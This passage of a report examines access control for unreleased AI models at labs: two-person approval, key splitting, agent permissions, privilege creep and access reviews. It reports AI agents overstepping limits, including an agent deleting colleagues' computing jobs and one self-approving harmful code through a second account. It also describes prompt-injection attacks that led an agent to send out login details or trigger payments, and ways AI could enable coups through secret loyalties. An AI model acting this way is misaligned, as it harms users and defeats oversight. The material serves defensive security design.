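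If people become compromised independently, 26% and 0.12% are upper bounds on the yearly chance of collusion, because two compromised people may be unable to help each other. One may work for a foreign government and the other for a competitor, and neither can safely ask a colleague whether he is also stealing. Their compromises also have to overlap in time. If each lasts a month before someone discovers it, two that begin at random points in the same year overlap about one time in six.

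One of the two people must also have permission to make the request, and the other to approve it. A lab can make collusion less likely by letting software choose the approver at random. If two of 50 people are working together and one of them makes a request, the chance that the software picks the other is 1 in 49. But a random approver may know little about the requester's work. Maria's project lead knew she had a test to run, but he also wanted the results. For the riskiest requests, the lab could ask the lead to confirm the need and a random custodian to approve the action.

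The bounds no longer hold if one campaign reaches many people at once, as coercion and phishing both tend to do. In the earlier example, nobody is at risk in nine years out of ten, and everyone has a 1% chance of compromise in the tenth. Among 50 people, the average yearly chance of at least two compromises is about 0.9%, more than seven times what it would be if compromises were independent. Approvers in different offices, with different managers and different kinds of laptops, are harder to compromise together.

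### Approvers who agree too easily

A thief doesn't need an accomplice if an honest colleague mistakenly approves the request. Among 50 people, the chance that at least one is compromised is 4.9%, about 41 times the chance that at least two are. Honest approvers would have to stop nearly 98% of bad requests to keep the risk from their mistakes below the upper bound on the risk from collusion.

People who review long runs of harmless requests are unlikely to be that careful. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, an approver who handles 20 requests per working day will see one about every two years. Anthropic saw this effect in February 2026 among its own staff, who were reviewing commands written by its coding tool, Claude Code. The tool usually showed employees any command not on their approved list before running it. Their review appeared weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful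 command look relevant to the task. Anthropic thought reviewers had probably become less cautious because they almost never found anything malicious. Most users also approved code changes and simple commands automatically.

An engineer who approves a stream of small commands from a program is probably less careful than a custodian who gets one request a week to copy a model's weights. The finding is still a reason not to put every minor permission under the two-person rule, because approvers who get used to approving minor requests carelessly may do the same with serious ones.

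A company can measure how careful its approvers are by planting false requests. Anthropic tested its automated monitor for Claude Code this way, and the monitor caught 91% of 187 artificial attacks. Anthropic has not published a similar figure for the people who approve access to weights. Planted requests also help approvers stay alert, because approvers then see a bad request every month or so instead of every two years.

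A dishonest requester can also keep asking different approvers until one agrees. If each has an independent 10% chance of agreeing to a bad request, the chance that at least one of five agrees is 41%. The software should therefore show every approver the earlier refusals and send any repeated request to the security team.

Approvers may also say yes because they are afraid to refuse. A junior engineer whose manager asks for the weights may worry more about next month's performance review than about the small chance that the manager is a thief. Colleagues of equal rank may also feel pressure to agree. If two custodians approve each other's requests every week, they may start to take refusals as insults. The approver should come from a different part of the company, and nobody should be able to punish a refusal. Approvers also need a common standard. The inspector general faulted the NSA for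 not identifying specific steps to make approvers use consistent processes when they granted privileged access or authority to transfer data.

Emergency overrides weaken the rule if staff use them for convenience. Suppose the lab's custodians make 300 requests a year. If only three used the override, each would attract attention, but if 60 did, a thief's override would look like any other. Little has been published about overrides at AI companies. In May 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls as work it still had to do, but it did not say how many there were or whether any concerned two-party control.

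The best remedy for routine overrides is to have enough approvers on call, including at night. But every extra approver is another person an attacker could compromise. Raising the group from 20 to 50 people increases the chance of at least two being compromised about sixfold, from 0.02% to 0.12%. A lab might reasonably accept this increase if the larger group almost eliminates overrides, since one compromised person can use an override alone.

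### Can the rule bind executives and security administrators?

The two-person rule constrains someone only if they can't carry out the action alone, choose or punish the approver, or change the rule. Ordinary employees usually meet all three conditions. Security administrators may not, because they run the software that checks for approval. An administrator with full control of that software could create a fake approver or remove the check.

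A company can reduce its dependence on any one administrator by encrypting the weights and splitting the key among several people. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is a number, and the company draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number. It gives each custodian a different point on the line and then destroys the original key. Two points determine a line, so any two custodians can recover the key by finding where their line crosses the axis. One point alone is useless, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere.

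For example, if the key is 7 and the line rises by 3 at each step, one custodian gets the height at step 1, which is 10, and another gets the height at step 2, which is 13. Together they can work out that the line rises by 3 per step and subtract 3 from 10 to get the key, 7. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around, so a single share reveals nothing about the key.

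This protects stored copies, but not a model in use. A server needs the weights in readable form in its memory to answer prompts, and its administrator may be able to copy them. The company can have separate teams run the servers and maintain the approval system, so that no one can both log in to the servers and change the approval system. Changes to the approval system should need one person from each team.

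A chief executive rarely has the technical skill or permissions to copy a model alone, but can tell one engineer to copy it and another to approve. Withholding permissions from the chief executive's account is easy and also protects against an intruder who steals the account, but it doesn't stop the chief executive from giving those orders.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that AI companies deal with this problem by the time AI can replace their human researchers or dramatically speed up progress. Companies would probably then need an internal usage policy, with controls or monitoring to stop anyone from bypassing it, including the chief executive and the technical staff with the broadest permissions. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it alone. Its own plan for that stage relies on keeping central logs and searching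 them with AI, which may reveal misuse by an executive but does not by itself prevent it.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary on an earlier version of the policy, Zvi objected that the policy depends on trusting Anthropic, because the company judges its own arguments and can change the policy at any time. Two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, normally approve the company's risk reports, but the chief executive runs the company that employs the officer. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on how little risk Anthropic adds beyond what competitors already pose, the board and the trust that helps choose it must also approve the report. Zvi would extend their veto to any substantial increase in capabilities, and would also like technical staff to have a veto.

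These approvals concern the development and release of models, but a company could use the same approach for access. Any exception for an executive could require approval from a security officer whom only the board can dismiss. The software would notify the board of each exception, so the board would find out even if an executive had pressured the officer into approving it. This would constrain a chief executive acting alone, but it would fail if the officer were the chief executive's ally or if the chief executive controlled the board.

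### AI-enabled coups and the case against small groups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) gives a more serious reason to apply this requirement to executives. People who seize power have usually needed help from many others, such as soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse or raise the alarm. Sufficiently advanced AI could replace these helpers, so a very small group, or even one person, might be able to stage a coup in an established democracy.

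They described three ways this could happen. Political or military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them. The head of an AI project could build systems with a secret loyalty, such as military robots that pass every security test and later turn on the government that bought them. Or senior people in a company or government could have exclusive access to AI that surpasses humans at planning, persuasion, cyberattacks or weapons design, and use it to gain power step by step.

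Narrow access tiers make exclusive access more likely. Suppose the hypothetical lab cuts the number of people who can use its strongest model from 600 to ten. The chance that a thief compromises at least one person with access falls from 45% to 1%. But if the chief executive chooses the ten, the other 590 can no longer see what the model can do or use it to check on the leaders. The two-person rule offers little protection here, because the ten can approve each other's requests.

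Davidson and colleagues proposed that AI projects write and enforce rules against such misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several stakeholders. Governments should set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee AI companies more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A two-person rule for changes to training code would also make secret loyalties harder to build in, at least if the reviewer doesn't answer to the person who wants them.

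A company can share a system widely and still restrict access to it by treating each permission separately. It can let hundreds of employees, and perhaps some outside institutions, use the safeguarded model while only a few people can request its weights or a helpful-only version. Leaders then have no monopoly on most of what the model can do, and a thief still has few accounts to target. The remaining danger is that the helpful-only version might assist with a seizure of power when the safeguarded one would refuse. The people who approve requests for that version should include someone the executives did not choose.

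This compromise doesn't work for abilities too dangerous to share even with safeguards, such as finding weaknesses in widely used cryptography. A company could instead let outsiders inspect the logs and veto certain uses, without giving them the model. Government officials are the obvious candidates, but one agency should not hold the veto alone, because Davidson and colleagues counted officials among the people who might abuse exclusive access.

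Nobody has staged a coup this way, so the argument depends on predictions about what AI will be able to do and how far ahead one developer will be. The danger is smaller if competitors have similar models. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately found the weaknesses in cryptography, so neither company had that ability to itself. A lead of a few months could still be enough if AI speeds up its own development. Companies would also have the strongest commercial reason to keep their best models internal during that period.

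## AI agents that act with employees' permissions

A company can count the people allowed to use an unreleased model, but many of the requests now come from AI agents. In these programs, a model works through a task by itself, running commands, editing files and sometimes starting other agents. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. The company now calls such access routine and says it makes its developers more productive.

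Anthropic does not plan to release "Model 2", an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to thezvi. As models get better at this work, staff will hand over more of it, along with the permissions it requires.

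### One permission, many workers

In the simplest arrangement, an agent runs under the account of the employee who started it and inherits all of that person's permissions. An engineer who asks an agent to fix one program also gives it access to every other program they can edit.

The agent also works much faster than the person the company designed the access tier for. When Maria's project lead gave her five days with the helpful-only model, he probably pictured her typing questions. At 50 conversations a day, she would have 250 over the five days. If she instead ran 20 agents that each sent 1,000 prompts a day, they would send 100,000 prompts under the same approval.

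Accidents also become more frequent, because agents run more commands than a person does. Suppose one command in 100,000 accidentally destroys a colleague's work. An engineer who types 200 commands a day would do this about once every two years, while 20 agents running 1,000 commands each would do it every five days. The engineer may not know how many agents are running. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems in which one AI decides which others to call on, with little human oversight.

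### Anthropic's unmonitored agents

Section 5.2.5 of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes such a mistake. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that ran without the usual permission checks. None of this activity was monitored. One of the agents then deleted many computing jobs that people had running on the cluster.

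Anthropic found out because the jobs disappeared. It believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have kept the permission checks in place. Its monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of such clusters, though it was working to extend it.

The employee had legitimate access to the cluster, so stricter limits on who could use it might not have prevented the deletion. Allowing the agent to delete only jobs it had started would have prevented the mistaken deletion, because the attempt would have produced an error message.

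On 31 August, Anthropic wrote that its use of autonomous agents had reached a scale that "traditional access and monitoring approaches weren't built for". Its security team had noticed the problem in early April and started a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic began requiring internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating, and cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to sensitive systems. After outside security tests of its models went wrong in July, it extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents. It was also building controls to prevent staff from accidentally using agents with weaker safeguards, which would help an engineer who reuses old instructions without checking them.

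### The confused deputy

An agent that runs under an employee's account can do at most what the employee can. A shared agent serves many people from its own account, so it may have permissions that the person asking lacks. If it uses those permissions to do something that person isn't allowed to do, security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, which Hardy described in 1988.

In the classic example, retold in *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a company's compiler (a program that translates code) had permission to write usage statistics into a protected directory that also held the billing file. A user ran the compiler and told it to save debugging output to the billing file. The user had no right to alter that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing file.

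*Proof-of-Continuity* turns this into a definition. Let Priv(U) be the set of permissions that user U has, and Priv(D) the set that a deputy D has. A confused deputy occurs when, for some permission p:

*p is not in Priv(U), p is in Priv(D), U sends D a request, and D exercises p as a consequence.*

The definition doesn't require bad intentions. In the hypothetical lab, Tom works in sales, and his role lets him use only the public model. The testing team has put a shared agent in the company's chat system to answer questions about test results. Its account has the tester role because it sometimes needs to rerun a test on the new model.

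Tom pastes a customer's contract into the chat and asks the agent whether the new model could summarise it. The chat system allows the request because any employee may message the agent. The agent tests this by sending the contract to the new model. The model service checks the account behind the prompt, finds the tester role and returns a summary, which the agent posts for Tom. Tom now has the new model's output, although his role doesn't give him access to the model, and the model service has logged only the agent's name.

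Each check worked as designed, but if all 400 business staff can message the agent, 1,000 people can now get answers from the new model, not just the 600 on the access lists. The testing team could tell the agent to discuss only existing results, which would make a wrong action less likely but still possible.

### Requests hidden in documents

Agents make the problem harder than it was with the compiler, which followed fixed rules. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three reasons. First, an agent's choices depend on the wording of its prompt and partly on chance. Second, authority passes through a chain of people, agents and services. Third, the harmful request can arrive inside a document or email that the agent reads, from someone who never contacted the agent directly.

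In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains a request for payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user authorised the first agent only to read. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service can verify who called it, but not that the request came from a stranger's email.

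Agents are prone to this because developers generally don't train models to question whether the sender of an instruction has the authority to give it, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out. The paper also describes a variant in which an agent that lacks a permission sets up and launches another agent that has it.

Anthropic tested the danger on its own staff in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but included an instruction to send the employee's cloud login details to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeats. In the definition's terms, the attacker was U, and the agent was a deputy with the employee's permissions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on which files the agent could open and where it could send data would have helped, because the instruction came from the agent's legitimate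 user.

Models resist some attacks much better. On a benchmark of planted instructions, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, as did 5–6% of attackers who could adapt over 100 attempts. But if 1,000 agents read the same malicious page and each has an independent 0.1% chance of obeying it, there is a 63% chance that at least one will, just as there would be with 1,000 employees. Copies of one model are probably even less independent than colleagues, so an attack that works on one may well work on most of them.

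### An identity for each agent

If agents share their users' accounts, a reviewer can't tell from the log whether an employee or one of her agents sent a prompt, and the security team can't stop one agent without locking her out. Giving each agent its own identity solves both problems. Anthropic does something similar in Claude Cowork, its product for office work. Each session gets a restricted credential that the company can revoke separately from the user's, and the user's credentials stay outside the machine that runs the agent's code.

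Anthropic has not settled whether agents in general should have their own identities or inherit their users' permissions, and suggests that the answer may be a blend. One workable blend is an agent that has its own name but uses its user's permissions, with its actions logged as "agent 12, acting for Maria". *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) would require cryptographic proof at every step, so that a service can trace an agent's authority back to the human who granted it, however many agents have passed the work along.

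Giving agents separate identities can weaken per-account limits. Under RAND's quota of 1 GB a month per researcher, 50 researchers would need two months to take a useful copy of a model. If each of them ran 20 agents with their own quotas, they could take it in three days. The company should count an agent's use toward its owner's quota.

### Permissions no wider than the overlap

Borrowed permissions still need to be narrower than the user's. A simple rule is:

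*agent's permissions = user's permissions ∩ task's permissions*

The symbol ∩ means whatever is in both sets. Tom's first set contains only the public model, so the shared agent can't use the new model for him, though it can for Maria. When an engineer wants one program fixed, the second set contains only that program's files.

When one agent hands work to another, the second should be limited to the permissions that applied to the first, even if its own account allows more. Permissions can then shrink but not grow along the chain, which *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls privilege attenuation. In the invoice example, the finance agent would inherit only read permission, so the payment would fail.

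Some deputies are useful when they can do more than their users, and a strict overlap rule would prevent this. Tom may have a good reason to know the new model's average test score, even though he shouldn't read the dangerous questions behind it. The rule would deny him the average too. The lab could give the agent one fixed function that returns only averages, much as RAND suggested checked functions for research on weights.

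Somebody also has to decide which permissions a task needs. This is easy for "fix this program" but hard for an open-ended task like "find out why training is slow", which could involve almost any system in the company. An engineer in a hurry will tend to list everything. For open-ended tasks, the lab could give the agent only read permission at first and let it request more as it goes.

Even a correct overlap of permissions doesn't control what an agent remembers. If the shared agent keeps notes while helping Maria, it may later tell Tom something from them that he isn't allowed to see, without using any permission he lacks. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate requirement called data isolation, under which information may flow only where permissions allow. The shared agent therefore needs separate notes for each user,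 or at least for each role.

The framework by Siu and colleagues also shows why software cannot easily check all of this. The same command to delete a file may be proper or harmful, depending on who asked for it and why. A perfect check would have to identify which of the many texts in the model's context caused the action. They define functions that would supply this information, but accept that perfect versions may not exist. The overlap rule is cruder, but ordinary access-control software can enforce it without interpreting the model's behaviour.

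### Credentials that expire and steps that need approval

An agent's credential should expire when its task ends, or sooner. Expiry makes a stolen credential less useful. It also cuts off access for what *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls orphaned instances, agents that keep running after the agent supervising them has stopped. When Maria's access to the helpful-only model ends on Friday evening, the credentials of all the agents she started should expire too. An agent can do a lot in an hour, so the lab could also limit how many actions each credential allows.

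Approval works only if agents rarely need it, because people become careless when they have to approve many requests. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved about 93% of its permission requests. The company then confined the agent to a sandbox where it could work freely but had no network access by default, which reduced the requests by 84%. *Intelligent AI Delegation* similarly proposes standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse and stricter, risk-dependent permissions for high-stakes work.

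In the lab, an agent could edit and test code in its own workspace without asking. It would need a person's approval to delete other people's computing jobs or use the helpful-only model on a dangerous topic. For actions under the two-person rule, such as copying weights, both participants must be human. According to ai.rud.is, an agent running without its normal safeguards in a UK AI Security Institute test tried to slip harmful code into an open-source project and used a second account it controlled to approve the change. Requiring approvers to touch a physical login key would make this much harder, because software can't touch the key.

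### Research systems with no employee behind them

The overlap rule assumes that an agent works for a particular person. Stix and colleagues expected AI systems to become a separate user group inside companies, and possibly the only users of some models. An AI research system that picks its own experiments and runs for months would have no single employee whose permissions it could use.

Stix and colleagues suggested that a company's internal usage policy define an AI research system's own access rights. They cited Google DeepMind's proposal to treat an AI system as "a principal", meaning a party with its own identity and access control. Otherwise, the system might have permission to alter its own weights, its successor's training or the tools that oversee it, because these are part of the research environment.

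The formal model of roles can accommodate an AI agent, since it already allows a user to be a program. The hypothetical lab could create a role that lets the agent read experiment code and launch training runs within a fixed computing budget. A static constraint would bar the agent from any role that lets it edit the logs, the access rules or the tests its successor has to pass.

Stix and colleagues also suggested capping the share of critical code that one internal AI system may write by itself, and strictly reviewing that code before the company uses it. A cap could work for access control and monitoring code, but a cap on all code would be unrealistic at a company where AI writes about 90 per cent of it. The choice of reviewer matters as much as the cap, because a second copy of the same model may miss the flaws that the first one introduced.

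Each such system also needs a named employee who can shut it down and must justify its permissions. Resignations and team changes normally prompt someone to remove an employee's access, but these events don't occur with a program.

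## How permissions accumulate and how periodic reviews remove them

Employers usually close an employee's accounts when she resigns, but they pay less attention to smaller changes. A researcher who finishes a project or hands a task to a colleague may keep the permissions that went with it. Security specialists call this build-up privilege creep. It can turn a short list of people with access to an unreleased model into a long one, even if every addition was reasonable at the time.

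### Why people keep permissions they no longer need

Permissions often accumulate when staff change jobs within a company. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale reported a trading loss of $7.2 billion. *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, 2009) recounts that the employee responsible had moved from monitoring trades in a compliance role to making them, and that the bank had not removed his old access rights. He used those rights, and what he had learned in compliance, to trade far beyond the bank's limits.

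Bauer and colleagues interviewed 13 people who managed access to rooms or files at five universities and non-profit organisations. Six described not being told about staff changes that should have altered someone's access. A manager knows when a job changes, but an administrator edits the permissions, so removing access depends on the manager telling the administrator.

One network administrator in the study resisted temporary exceptions because they are easy to forget. Another refused to enter any in the access system and had security guards keep a separate list of people allowed into certain rooms.

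Copying spreads old permissions to new staff. When a researcher joins a team, the quickest request is "give her the same access as Daniel", which includes everything Daniel has collected in four years. Similarly, someone who joins a group to open one folder also gets all the group's other permissions, including any that an administrator adds later. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) gives an example from December 2021, when Amazon's cloud division accidentally added permission to read stored files to a ready-made support policy that should have shown only information about those files.

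Deadlines encourage administrators to grant broad permissions. If a training run stops overnight because an account lacks a permission, the administrator on call can grant a dozen permissions in a minute instead of spending an hour finding the right one. *Optimization of Access Control Policies*, a paper reprinted in a dissertation by Groll (2025), lists granting excess permissions to meet immediate business needs as one reason access rules multiply. *Multiview*, a paper on diagnosing refused access, warns that people may not notice an overly broad fix until an attacker has exploited it.

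All these causes persist because missing access is much easier to notice than excess access. An engineer who can't open a file complains within minutes, but nobody complains about being able to open too many. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that reviewers face the same imbalance. If a reviewer wrongly removes a permission, colleagues soon find out and blame that reviewer alone. A wrong approval goes unnoticed, and the reviewer shares any blame with everyone who approved the permission before.

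### A researcher with 18 permissions who needs two

Suppose Elena, one of the 180 researchers in the hypothetical lab, receives six permissions a year at regular intervals and needs each for four months. She then needs two at any time (6 per year × 1/3 of a year). If nobody removes any, she holds 18 after three years, and an intruder who takes over her account gets all of them.

Now suppose each permission expires after 90 days unless she still needs it. She renews each one on day 90 but no longer needs it on day 180, so it lapses. She gains six permissions a year and each lasts about half a year, so on average she holds 6 × 1/2 = 3.

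The one extra permission results from checking only every 90 days. Expiry still helps when some renewals are careless. If Elena renewed half of the unneeded permissions each time they came up, she would hold about 4.4 on average, still far fewer than 18.

### Recertification, step by step

Most companies rely on recertification rather than letting every permission expire. Someone must periodically confirm each permission or have it removed. Baumer and colleagues cite financial and health-care rules, including the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, that require such reviews.

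The lab begins by listing who holds which permissions, including those that people have through groups and roles. Elena's permissions take up 18 lines, and any agents with their own accounts need separate lines. A large organisation's list can have hundreds of thousands of lines, so the lab should start with permissions for the weights and the helpful-only models.

Each line then needs a reviewer, usually someone responsible for either the employee or the permission. Elena's manager knows what she is working on but may not know what "read access to cluster 7" allows, while the cluster's owner knows what it allows but may never have met Elena. For the riskiest permissions, the lab can ask both to review the line.

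The reviewer also needs evidence, starting with the date Elena last used the permission. In a dissertation on the quality of access rules, Kern (2026) warns that usage logs may be missing or ambiguous, and that privacy law may restrict them because employers could use them for surveillance. He recommends also looking at the history of changes to people's jobs and permissions. At a pharmaceutical technology company with 35,559 digital identities, Kern and his colleagues looked for patterns in this history, such as a role that people usually receive when they join a certain department. They found 1,157 role assignments that contradicted the strongest patterns. The company's experts checked a selection and found likely cases of excess access, but didn't have time to investigate them all.

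Next, the reviewer decides whether to keep, narrow or remove the permission. If neither the manager nor the owner can explain why Elena has it, the lab could suspend it for two weeks, with a quick way to restore it. This makes a wrong removal less disruptive, so reviewers have less reason to keep a permission when in doubt.

After a reviewer decides to remove a permission, software should revoke it, end any open sessions and cancel the credentials of agents that were using it. Someone other than the reviewer should then check that the account can no longer do what the permission allowed, because an employee may have had the same permission through two groups and the administrator may have removed them from only one. This second person should also recheck a sample of the reviewer's approvals.

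### What reviewers do in practice

When access reviews fail, it is usually because reviewers approve permissions in bulk. For example, a manager with 300 lines to review by Friday might select them all and click "keep". Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, interviewed people about access reviews and found that scale, technical complexity, frequency, human error and exceptional cases all cause problems. Requiring written explanations doesn't necessarily help. One expert told Baumer and colleagues about a reviewer who typed question marks when a system required a note for each permission.

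Little has been published on how much excess access reviewers miss. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) notes that real access policies and logs are rarely public, and no frontier AI company has published the results of a review of staff permissions. The best figures come from a few studies elsewhere.

Baumer and colleagues asked ten specialists what share of permissions in medium and large organisations is excessive, and the average estimate was 22.8%. Reviewers at one large telecommunications company removed a far smaller share. Kern reports that they made 71,464 decisions about 10,891 employees and kept 93.9% of the permissions, which implies that they removed about 6%. Baumer and colleagues cite the same study for a removal rate of 1.2%, and neither source explains the difference. If the specialists' estimate applied to this company, its reviewers removed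 at most 27% of the excess permissions at the 6% rate, or 5% at the 1.2% rate.

Kern and his colleagues also looked for wrong approvals at this company. Their software learned each reviewer's habits from past decisions, then compared each approval with what other reviewers would probably have decided. It flagged 33 approvals in part of the data as suspicious, and the company's experts confirmed that 30 were mistakes. The software can give a lab a short list of approvals to recheck, but this result doesn't show how many mistakes it missed.

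Baumer and colleagues then tested reviewers under easier conditions. They gave 102 participants, mostly students of business computing and IT security, a one-page description of a fictional marketing department and 160 permissions to review. Half the permissions were excessive, and the description gave enough information to decide every case. One group saw "keep" already selected, another saw "remove" already selected, and a third had to choose without a default.

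On average, participants took 22 minutes, or about eight seconds per decision. Of the permissions they kept, 22% were excessive. The group with "remove" preselected kept 52% of permissions, compared with 58% in the group without a default, but its decisions were no more accurate overall. Both defaults saved time and made the task less frustrating. Six participants finished within six minutes and scored 77% on the study's accuracy measure, compared with 91% for all participants. A lab could therefore recheck unusually fast reviews first.

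Jaferian and colleagues had a similar result when they tried to improve the screens reviewers use. In a test with 340 participants, reviews were more efficient with their design than with two commercial systems in five of seven tasks, but more accurate in only one and less accurate in another. Better software seems to help reviewers finish sooner but doesn't seem to help them much in judging what a colleague needs, so a lab gains more from giving reviewers fewer permissions to judge.

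### Unused permissions in cloud software

Programs accumulate permissions too, and researchers can measure the excess more exactly because a program's code shows which permissions it uses. Yeboah-Duako and Datta analysed 789 open-source applications that run on Amazon's cloud. They traced every call the code made to a cloud service, worked out the minimum permissions those calls needed, and compared that minimum with what the developers had granted.

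Of the applications studied, 47.7% had excess permissions. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. The average application had 683 and needed 2.4, because some developers used wildcards, which grant every permission that matches a pattern. One wildcard can allow every action on a storage service when the program only reads a single file. Twelve applications had unneeded permissions that let them interfere with monitoring, for example by turning off logs.

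The causes resemble those among staff. In 88.6% of the applications, all the functions shared one set of permissions, much as a team might copy one member's access to everyone else. One developer had granted 126 permissions for an image-recognition service that the program never called. Another had left in 517 permissions for installing the software, out of the application's 570. When Yeboah-Duako and Datta tested reduced permissions on a few of the applications, only one function broke.

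These are public projects, so the figures don't measure how much excess access a frontier lab's staff or agents have. The method also misses some calls, so it may underestimate what a program needs. But a lab could use it on its own internal tools, where nobody's job title or seniority complicates the decision. It is less useful for AI agents, because their code doesn't determine in advance what they will do.

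### Calendar reviews, usage limits and default expiry

A lab can remove old permissions on fixed dates, after a period without use, or by default unless someone renews them. The table applies these methods to Elena. The two partial catch rates for annual reviews are the upper limits calculated from the telecommunications company's data. The row for unused permissions assumes that she uses each one regularly until she no longer needs it, then stops using it.

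| Method | Permissions Elena holds after three years |
|---|---|
| No removal | 18 |
| Annual review that catches 5% of the excess | 16 or 17 |
| Annual review that catches 27% | 11 |
| Annual review that catches everything | 2, rising to 8 before the next review |
| Removal after 90 days without use | 3 or 4 |
| Expiry after 90 days, renewed if needed | 3 |

Fixed review dates are easy for an auditor to check, but they require a manager to judge every permission at once. Without earlier removals, the third annual review would cover 3,240 permissions held by Elena and the other 179 researchers. With 90-day expiry, each new permission comes up for renewal twice, so the group would make 2,160 renewal decisions a year, or about nine per working day. Researchers who know whether they still need the permission would make most of these decisions.

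More frequent reviews help only if people take part. Bauer and colleagues interviewed an administrator who sent out access lists every month, but two people who received such lists checked them only once or twice a year. In *Rethinking User Access Certifications*, an article for auditors, Schira (2018) suggests reviewing high-risk access quarterly and read-only access annually, with extra reviews when someone's role changes. A company can also track the share of permissions that reviewers remove, though Schira warns that a very low share may mean either excellent controls or tired reviewers. Planting a few permissions that reviewers should obviously remove would help a lab tell which is true.

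Removing permissions after a period without use requires no judgement from a manager, but use is a poor measure of need. A custodian may go a year without using an emergency permission and then need it immediately. A forgotten permission stays active if an intruder uses it, or if an agent does so while checking every system it can reach. The method is weakest for the permission to chat with the newest model, because hundreds of employees may use it daily for work that an older model could do, and so never lose it.

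Expiry is the best default because it removes excess access even when nobody has noticed it, and people who lose access they need will ask for it back. It does interrupt work. One organisation in the study by Bauer and colleagues gave temporary staff automatic end dates, and sometimes locked someone out because a manager had forgotten to report a change of plan. A lab can reduce this problem by warning people a week before their access expires. It should also make the riskiest permissions harder to renew, because a "renew all" button would bring back bulk approval. Some permissions, such as access to a helpful-only model, should last only days and follow the just-in-time procedure.

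Annual reviews are especially weak at an AI company because new models replace old ones quickly. Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February 2026, and by 4 August, a little over five months later, the UK AI Security Institute was reporting an incident from its tests of Mythos 5. Even if annual reviews catch every unneeded permission, each one stays in place for six months on average, which means many permissions for a model would remain after the company had a stronger one.

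A permission to use "the current internal model" can also grow between reviews, because it extends to each new model. One that a manager approved in January 2026 would have covered Mythos Preview a month later. The lab should name the model version in each permission and end it after 90 days or when a major new version replaces the old one, whichever comes first. Anyone who still needs the old model could renew, and the renewals would give the lab a current list of who can reach its retired models.

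### Anthropic's clean-up in 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to harden its defences. Anthropic gave three reasons: its agents had outgrown older methods of access control, Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and the company was adding infrastructure too quickly for a security team of fixed size to keep up.

The company reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to the systems that hold its customers' data and its model weights. It also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, and retired old infrastructure configurations and shared internal services. Shared services can contribute to privilege creep because teams can keep access they no longer need, and an administrator may hesitate to close a service without knowing who would be affected.

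Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before its members could return to their previous work, and most teams had met them by early summer. This design is sensible because it gives teams a strong incentive to give up permissions they don't need, which a manager who reviews a list once a year doesn't have.

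The work continued after most teams returned. Anthropic has a list of security improvements and aims to complete a strong majority of them by 1 July 2027. In May, it postponed the first phase of two more experimental projects from 15 May to 30 September to free people for this work. In October, it added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms.

Anthropic hasn't published how many accounts had standing access before or after the clean-up, so outsiders can't tell what share it removed. It also hasn't disclosed the exit criteria or how many teams failed to meet them by early summer. Access to weights already expired automatically in 2025, but Anthropic hasn't said whether other sensitive permissions do, or how often anyone reviews them.

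Anthropic disclosed more about another clean-up that month. It froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which it trains models by trial and error, for roughly a month. Their owners had to test and fix them, and each repaired environment had to be recertified before it was used in training again. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments. It also admitted that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. A manager reviewing staff permissions makes the same kind of mistake by approving access that a colleague no longer needs.

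Permissions also build up again after a single clean-up. If the lab cut Elena's 18 permissions to the two she needs and changed nothing else, she would be back at 18 in two years and eight months. Anthropic could show whether its reduction has lasted by publishing the number of accounts with standing access each quarter, as a percentage of the number in April 2026. An attacker would learn little from the percentage because it doesn't reveal how many accounts exist or who holds them.

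## Recorded failures of limits on access to unreleased models

Permissions can build up slowly, as Elena's did, but a single setting can give thousands of people the wrong access at once. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that about 50,000 outside workers had used its models without the classifiers that should have blocked help with biological weapons. It also disclosed a second case, in which contractors accessed Mythos Preview without permission.

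### Eleven months without biological classifiers

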